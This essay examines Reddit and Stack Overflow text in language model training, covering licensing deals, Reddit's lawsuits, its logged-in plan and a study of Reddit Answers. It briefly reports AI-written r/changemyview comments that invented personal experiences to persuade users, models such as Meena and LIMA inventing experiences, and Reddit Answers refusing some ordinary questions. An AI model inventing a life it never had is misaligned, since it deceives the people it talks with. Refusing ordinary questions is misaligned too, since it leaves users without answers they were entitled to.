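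The scores depend heavily on which model does the scoring. With the tuned model as scorer, human replies lowered the chance of a price rise by 0.23, while the base model's figures imply that the same replies raised it by about 0.07. The choice of scorer therefore changes whether people on r/wallstreetbets appear to discourage or encourage each other. The base model's replies were also clearly more optimistic than the human ones when the tuned model scored them. The only result that held under both scorers was that the tuned model was more optimistic than the base model.

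A close match in average optimism is also weak evidence that the base model had learned to write like the forum's users. Human replies were scored as changing the outlook only slightly, so a rambling reply that barely mentioned the company could have come fairly close to the human average. Balasubramaniam and colleagues didn't vary the pretraining data, and both versions of Mistral were trained on whatever forum text it contained. Testing a version of Mistral trained without r/wallstreetbets would show whether the base model needed that forum's text to match its users' optimism, or could have inferred it from the post in the prompt.

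## Licensing deals with Reddit and Stack Overflow, and what they add

Until 2023, developers and researchers could usually get forum text for free. Reddit and Stack Overflow now sell access to theirs, and their customers include Google and OpenAI. Google and OpenAI evidently think forum text is worth paying for, but the contracts are private, and the prices are weak evidence of whether the text changes a model's conversational style.

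### The end of free access

For years, Reddit let outside software request posts and comments through a free interface, or API. An independent project called Pushshift used the API to copy almost everything on the site soon after users posted it, and published the copies as large files. The Reddit text in BlenderBot, OPT and Dolma came from Pushshift.

In April 2023, Reddit announced that it would charge heavy users of its API. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, argued that some of the world's largest companies shouldn't get the data for nothing. In May, Reddit cut off Pushshift and later restored access only for moderators it had approved. The developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, calculated that the new price of $0.24 per 1,000 requests would cost him about $20 million a year, so he closed the app. Thousands of subreddits went private in protest that June, but Reddit kept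 the charges.

Many people had already downloaded the Pushshift files, and copies kept circulating. The new rules therefore mainly restricted access to what users wrote afterward, and did little to keep AI developers from Reddit's first 17 years or so of conversation.

### What Google and OpenAI bought

Reddit was then preparing to sell shares to the public. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), a draft share prospectus, Huffman called the site's conversations "an invaluable dataset" for search, AI training and research. In January 2024, Reddit signed data licences worth $203.0 million over two to three years, a total that Secfi, a financial services company, quotes from the prospectus. Reddit expected at least $66.4 million of revenue from the licences in 2024.

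Google was paying $60 million a year, according to a Reuters report that 404 Media cited. If the $203 million included Google's contract, a two-year contract would make up 59% of the total and a three-year contract would make up 89%.

A licence can cover training, which changes a model's parameters; live access, which lets a company's software fetch recent posts; and display rights, which let the company show those posts to users. A chatbot can therefore quote a Reddit comment that it was never trained on. The table summarises what the companies announced and what reporters added.

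| Agreement | Announced | Price | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google | February 2024 | Reportedly $60 million a year | Training, live access, display in Google's products |
| Stack Overflow and Google | February 2024 | Not disclosed | Live access, display in Google's AI tools for programmers |
| Stack Overflow and OpenAI | May 2024 | Not disclosed | Improving OpenAI's models, display in ChatGPT with credit and links |
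| Reddit and OpenAI | May 2024 | Not disclosed | Live access, display in ChatGPT and, reportedly, training |

The forums also got access to Google's and OpenAI's AI models for their own products, and OpenAI agreed to advertise on Reddit. Three months before OpenAI's deal with Reddit, Robison (2024) reported in Fortune that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, owned 8.7% of Reddit, a stake potentially worth about $435 million. OpenAI said its chief operating officer led the negotiations and its independent board approved the agreement.

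None of the companies has published a separate price for using the data in training. Google might have paid mostly for fresh search results, or to avoid a lawsuit, so the $60 million isn't necessarily Google's estimate of what Reddit adds to a model.

### Protests and deletions at Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow's users objected to the agreement with OpenAI itself, whereas Reddit's users had mostly protested about the loss of apps. In May 2024, some Stack Overflow users tried to delete their answers, and others replaced theirs with protest messages, partly because the site doesn't let people delete an accepted answer. Moderators restored the original text and suspended some accounts, in at least one case for a week.

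Stack Overflow users had published their answers under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse the text if they credit the author and share adaptations on the same terms. An author can't withdraw that permission. Many contributors objected that a model would absorb their work without crediting them. OpenAI promised credits and links for answers that ChatGPT displayed, but nobody knows how to usefully credit one answer for its tiny effect on a model's parameters.

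The deletions are unlikely to have changed any model's behaviour. They were few compared with the millions of answers on the site, and moderators reversed many of them within hours. Even a successful deletion would only have removed the answer from later copies of the site, and older copies were already in use.

### A small part of Reddit's revenue

Reddit reports licensing income under "other revenue", which covers everything except advertising. The figures come from Reddit (2025), Barchart's *Reddit Could Limit Google's Access to Its Content* (2026) and Fischer's *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (2026).

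| Quarter | Other revenue | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $36 million | $585 million | 6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $39 million | $663 million | 6% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $48 million | About $895 million | 5% |

If Google paid $60 million a year, it would have supplied about $15 million of Reddit's $39 million in other revenue in the first quarter of 2026. That $15 million would be 2% of Reddit's total revenue for the quarter. Other revenue grew by 35% in the year to the third quarter, but its share of total revenue fell because advertising grew by 54%.

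The price per post is also very low, and the users who wrote the posts receive none of the money. According to Reddit, users wrote an average of 1.2 million posts and 7.5 million comments a day in 2023, or about 3.2 billion in the year. Even if Google's $60 million had paid only for new text and not the archive, it would come to less than two cents per post or comment.

### The suits against Anthropic and Perplexity

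Reddit has sued companies that it accuses of taking its data without a licence. It sued Anthropic in a San Francisco state court on 4 June 2025, claiming that Anthropic had scraped (automatically copied) its pages to train Claude. The complaint cites the 2021 paper in which Askell and colleagues listed promising subreddits.

Reddit sued Anthropic under state law rather than for copyright infringement. Reddit's users own what they write and give the site only a non-exclusive licence to it. Mondaq's *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims Not* (2026) lists five claims: breach of the site's user agreement, unjust enrichment, interference with Reddit's property, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims, which only federal courts can hear.

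Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back on 30 March 2026. According to Mondaq's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, she found that Reddit's content is the kind of material copyright covers, and described the site as a repository of "natural human language discussion". But each claim involved something more than copying, such as breaking rules about how to access the site.

In September 2026, a San Francisco judge largely refused to dismiss Reddit's suit against Anthropic (Berg, 2026, *Anthropic Can't Shake Reddit's AI Content-Scraping Suit*). According to National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026), the claims about the user agreement, contracts with users and unfair competition survived. Anthropic had partial success against the other two claims, but Reddit may amend them. National Law Review attributes the ruling to a federal court, probably by mistake, since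 the case had returned to state court in March.

The judge also considered a statement by Claude that it didn't know whether Reddit data used in its training had been deleted. This may be enough to let a claim proceed, but a model's account of its own training is poor evidence. Models sometimes get even their developer's name wrong, and Claude's statement doesn't show what Anthropic did with the data.

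#### Posts taken from Google's results

In October 2025, Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity in New York. Reddit alleges that SerpApi and two other scraping companies collected its posts for Perplexity indirectly, from Google's search results. It claims that they violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law, by bypassing Google's technical protections.

SerpApi (2026) replied that it had only read public search pages, that users own their posts, and that a company with a non-exclusive licence can't bring this kind of claim. Defenders of an open web have also criticised the suit, as in Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025). If Reddit wins, a site could gain some control over copies of its users' public posts on other sites.

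On 31 July 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan let most of Reddit's case against Perplexity and SerpApi continue (Weld, 2026, *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*). Punto Informatico's *Reddit contro Perplexity e SerpApi, la causa può proseguire* reports that Judge Paul Engelmayer dropped the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims but kept a conspiracy claim. SerpApi had won an early ruling in a similar suit by Google, but Engelmayer treated Reddit's case differently because Google had referred to its licences only in general terms, while Reddit said that its agreement with Google specifically bans some uses of the data.

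Perplexity later gave up its attempt to hire the law firm Proskauer Rose. Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit* reports that Reddit had objected because it was a former client of the firm.

Neither court has decided whether the defendants are liable. The rulings also don't depend on how the text affected any model. Anthropic could have broken the user agreement, or could win the case, whether or not the copied threads affected Claude's manner.

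### A possible break with Google

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit executives had discussed whether to renew the licence with Google. The agreement was close to expiring and the companies were negotiating, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Reddit Stock Is Dropping*. The executives worried mainly that Google's AI now answers many questions on the search page, so fewer people click through to Reddit and see its advertisements. Huffman had recently told investors that the partnerships with Google and OpenAI were still valuable to both sides.

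Reddit's shares fell by about 9% that day, cutting its market value by roughly $3.2 billion, more than 50 times what Google reportedly pays it in a year. Investors must have been worried about much more than the licence fee, most likely the visitors that Google sends to Reddit.

By early November 2026, neither Reddit nor Google appeared to have announced a renewal of the data licence. They did extend a separate cloud computing contract, which is easy to confuse with the licence. CNA's *Reddit shares plunge as Google's AI search squeezes traffic* reports that Reddit will keep using Google's cloud services until 2029 and has committed to spend $580 million on them over three years. That is an average of about $193 million a year, more than three times what Google reportedly pays for Reddit's data.

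#### The plan for logged-in access

On 29 October 2026, Reddit announced that it would become a mainly logged-in site. Velasco (2026), in *Reddit Will Force Users To Log In As Google AI Cannibalizes Search*, reports that Huffman presented the change partly as a way to protect an "extremely valuable corpus of data" that others were scraping to train chatbots. Huffman also expects logged-in users to spend more time on the site, and Reddit can target advertisements at them more precisely.

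The plan has several exceptions and is still at an early stage. According to Fischer:

- Anyone will still be able to open the homepage without an account.
- People who follow a link from a search engine or another site will still be able to read the linked content.
- Users will not have to give their real names, and the app will have a read-only incognito mode.
- Tests will begin outside the United States, and Reddit has yet to decide what else logged-out visitors can read.

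Reddit says most unauthorised scraping happens on pages that don't require a login. Requiring a login for them would make large-scale copying harder, but search visitors would be exempt, so a scraper could try to pass as someone arriving from Google. It could also copy text from Google's results, as Reddit accuses SerpApi of doing. Reddit intends to keep selling licences, so the plan would make paid access more important.

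### What a licence adds to the training text

Reddit wrote in its prospectus that its content was already "a foundational part" of how many leading language models had been trained. This is a good argument that forum text is valuable, but a weaker one that a licence is, because the developers of those models had mostly trained them without one. A licence can affect a model's character only if it provides something that the old archives didn't.

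| Part of the data | Availability without a licence | What the licensed version could change |
|---|---|---|
| Old posts and comments | Widely copied before 2023 | Mainly the legal position |
| New posts and comments | Harder to obtain in bulk | Recent facts, slang and attitudes |
| Votes | Included in old archives as of the time of copying | More complete scores, for ranking replies |
| Thread structure | Preserved in old archives, less reliably in web crawls | Better data on who answers whom in new threads |
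| Deletions | Old copies may still contain deleted text | Removal of text that users or moderators took down |

#### New posts

Reddit had over 17 billion posts and comments at the end of 2023 and more than 27 billion by the third quarter of 2026, according to Fischer. Over a third of the archive is therefore less than three years old. A model trained without this text would have less information about recent products, films and arguments, and might use slightly dated slang.

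A model trained only on the older archives probably wouldn't be much worse at playing an expert or a joker. People were already explaining things patiently and making puns in 2015, and those archives contain billions of examples. New text is most likely to affect a persona where attitudes have changed quickly, as they have toward AI. A model trained on recent threads would have many more complaints about chatbots to learn from, and Tice and colleagues' experiments suggest that writing about AI can influence how a model behaves as an assistant.

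The amount of new text is modest by pretraining standards. BlenderBot's shortened Reddit comments averaged about 38 tokens each. At that length, the 3.2 billion posts and comments from 2023 would contain around 120 billion tokens, or 2% of the text in Olmo 3's first training phase. Filters like Dolma's would remove much of that, though a developer could still give the rest a high mixture weight or save it for midtraining.

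#### Votes and thread structure

Votes may be more useful after pretraining than during it, because developers can use them to train preference models. But Reddit's votes worked less well than Stack Exchange's in the *WorldPM* comparison. A more complete set of Reddit votes would record users' taste for witty comments more accurately, but it would not make that taste better suited to an assistant.

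Thread structure could help a model learn how people respond to each other if the developer keeps it. A developer who trains on single comments, as Dolma's team did, gains nothing from the feed identifying which comment each reply answers. Google and OpenAI haven't published how they format the data they license.

#### Deletions

Deletions could affect persona because users take down posts they regret and moderators remove abuse. An archive that copied comments soon after they appeared, as Pushshift's did, can include text that was later deleted. A licensed feed can include notices showing the buyer which posts have been deleted.

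As an invented example, suppose that 20 of every 100 comments are hostile, and that users and moderators delete half of the hostile ones but only 5% of the rest. Of the 86 comments left, 10 are hostile, so the share falls from 20% to 12%. A model trained on the cleaned feed would have a lower prior for hostile speakers than one trained on the old archive of the same forum, but nobody has published a comparison of models trained on the two versions. Removing a post from the feed does not change models that have already trained on it.

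#### Reddit's claims against the evidence

In the prospectus, Huffman described Reddit as a community that rewards "candor and honest advice". Jen Wong, Reddit's chief operating officer, told Fischer that she didn't think anything was comparable to its collection of human experiences. Reddit sells this data, so it can be expected to emphasise the honest advice. The site does contain plenty of such advice, much of it from people with no reason to flatter the person asking, but it also contains the users who agreed with offensive comments three times as often as with inoffensive ones.

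No public ablation shows what a licensed feed adds. Google or OpenAI could test this fairly cheaply by midtraining two copies of the same model, one with the feed and one with an equal amount of other recent web text. They may have already done this, but without published results, outsiders can't tell whether the companies are buying character, facts, search results or legal safety.

### Retrieval can remove the forum's voice

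Huffman wrote to investors in July 2026 that "People don't want a summary of Reddit; they want Reddit," according to EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook* (2026). But Reddit has its own AI search tool, Reddit Answers, which finds relevant threads and summarizes them, quoting from the comments.

Such a tool relies on retrieval. When a user asks a question, software looks up text and adds it to the prompt, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. Given a prompt full of Reddit comments, a base model would probably continue with another Reddit comment, while a post-trained model instructed to write a summary would summarize them.

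In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) tested Reddit Answers with 10,000 questions based on real posts from 20 subreddits about subjects such as money, health, law and relationships. They submitted each question three times and collected 14.68 million comments from the threads the tool found.

#### Which comments it selects

The tool strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. The median selected comment had scored higher than 91% of its thread, compared with 45% for the median unselected comment. Direct replies to the post made up 92% of the selected comments, compared with 53% of all comments. The tool therefore draws very little on the exchanges further down a thread, where people question each other's advice.

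Comments that already sounded like an answer also had higher odds of selection. An increase of one standard deviation in formality raised the odds by 49%, while the same increase in experiential voice, meaning personal accounts of what someone did or felt, lowered them by 21%. Some of this pattern came from Reddit's users, whose votes also favoured formal comments over personal ones. Scores and position in the thread accounted for 37% of the association with experiential voice.

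Voters tended to give more toxic comments slightly better scores, but among comments with similar scores and positions, the tool was less likely to select the toxic ones.

#### How it rewrites them

For 1,000 of the questions, Goyal and colleagues compared the quoted comments with the tool's answers. They also asked two OpenAI models the questions and required them to search the web before answering.

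| Text | "I", "me", "my" and similar words | Toxicity score | Formality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted Reddit comments | 3.3% | 0.059 | 0.65 |
| Reddit Answers | 0.06% | 0.008 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.3% | 0.004 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 0.9% | 0.008 | 0.54 |

The Reddit commenters used a first-person word about once every 30 words, while Reddit Answers used one about once every 1,750. GPT-5 wrote less formally than the commenters but still used far fewer first-person words, so writing can be informal without including a personal story.

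An accurate summary requires much of this drop in first-person pronouns. If a commenter wrote "I refinanced and regretted it", the tool should attribute the regret to a user rather than claim it as its own. Meena and LIMA, by contrast, invented experiences. The drop therefore isn't a loss of quality in itself, but readers lose an obvious sign that a claim rests on one person's experience.

The tool refused to answer about 1% of the questions, sometimes because it treated them as questions about itself. One refusal included the words "As an AI, I don't have personal experiences or a physical body". The tool kept the usual persona of an AI assistant even though the comments in its prompt were written by people.

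Reddit Answers also had a more stable voice than its sources. When it retrieved exactly the same posts for a repeated question about one of the larger subreddits, it wrote almost identical text 90% of the time. Nearly all the variation came from retrieving different posts. A typical answer drew on about seven subreddits, each with its own habits and jokes, but was written in the same even prose.

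#### Few links to Reddit from OpenAI's models

Only 18 of the OpenAI models' 4,932 citations (0.4%) were to Reddit, even though OpenAI had a licence. When web search was optional, GPT-4o-mini used it for 3.6% of the questions and GPT-5 for 20%. The models often relied on official and medical sites, such as those of the US tax authority and the Mayo Clinic.

This result is evidence about retrieval, not training. A model could have learned to be sympathetic from millions of Reddit comments and still cite a hospital. Goyal and colleagues also used the models through OpenAI's API, and ChatGPT itself may display Reddit content more often.

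### The future supply of forum text

The value of a live feed depends on people continuing to post. At Stack Overflow, new questions have fallen to a small fraction of their peak. The decline began before ChatGPT's release and became much steeper afterward, as programmers started taking their questions to chatbots that had been trained partly on Stack Overflow's answers.

This is a serious problem for a model's knowledge, because new programming tools will have fewer public explanations of what goes wrong with them. It probably does little harm to the model's conversational style. The existing archive has millions of examples of someone answering a technical question clearly, and Lin and colleagues needed only three sample answers to draw out a similar style from a base model.

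Realtid's *Reddit har varit kung på internet i årtionden* (2026) reports an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that visits to Reddit fell 13% in the year to October 2026. But Reddit's own count of weekly users rose 16%, and the growth of the archive suggests that accounts, though not necessarily people, are posting somewhat more than in 2023.

Some of those accounts post text written by AI. In 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a subreddit where users invite others to challenge their opinions, revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there for months. Some of the comments described personal experiences that the AI couldn't have had. Users hadn't exposed the experiment. This is unsurprising, since participants in Bouleimen and colleagues' test often mistook AI-written threads for real ones.

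The share of Reddit that AI now writes is hard to estimate, because many comments are too short for detectors to classify reliably. Even a modest share would weaken Reddit's claim to sell human conversation and make the source of a model's persona harder to trace. If an assistant writes a polite, well-organised reply on a forum and another model trains on it, the second model learns an assistant's manner from what its developer counts as forum data.

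At the same time, people building open corpora are losing access to newer text. Since 2024, Stack Exchange has required people to log in before downloading its archive and to agree not to use it to train large language models, although the answers still carry a Creative Commons licence. Reddit's posts have no such licence, and its plan to require logins could remove more of them from public crawls.

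Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are adopting a new way for websites to control whether their content is used for AI training. Microsoft's version lets a site decide separately about use in AI search answers, so a forum could allow chatbots to quote its posts without allowing the posts to be used for training.

Independent researchers will still have the archives from before 2023, which contain almost no AI writing. Anyone without a licence will find it much harder to test what recent threads add, and the companies with licences have little commercial reason to publish what they find.
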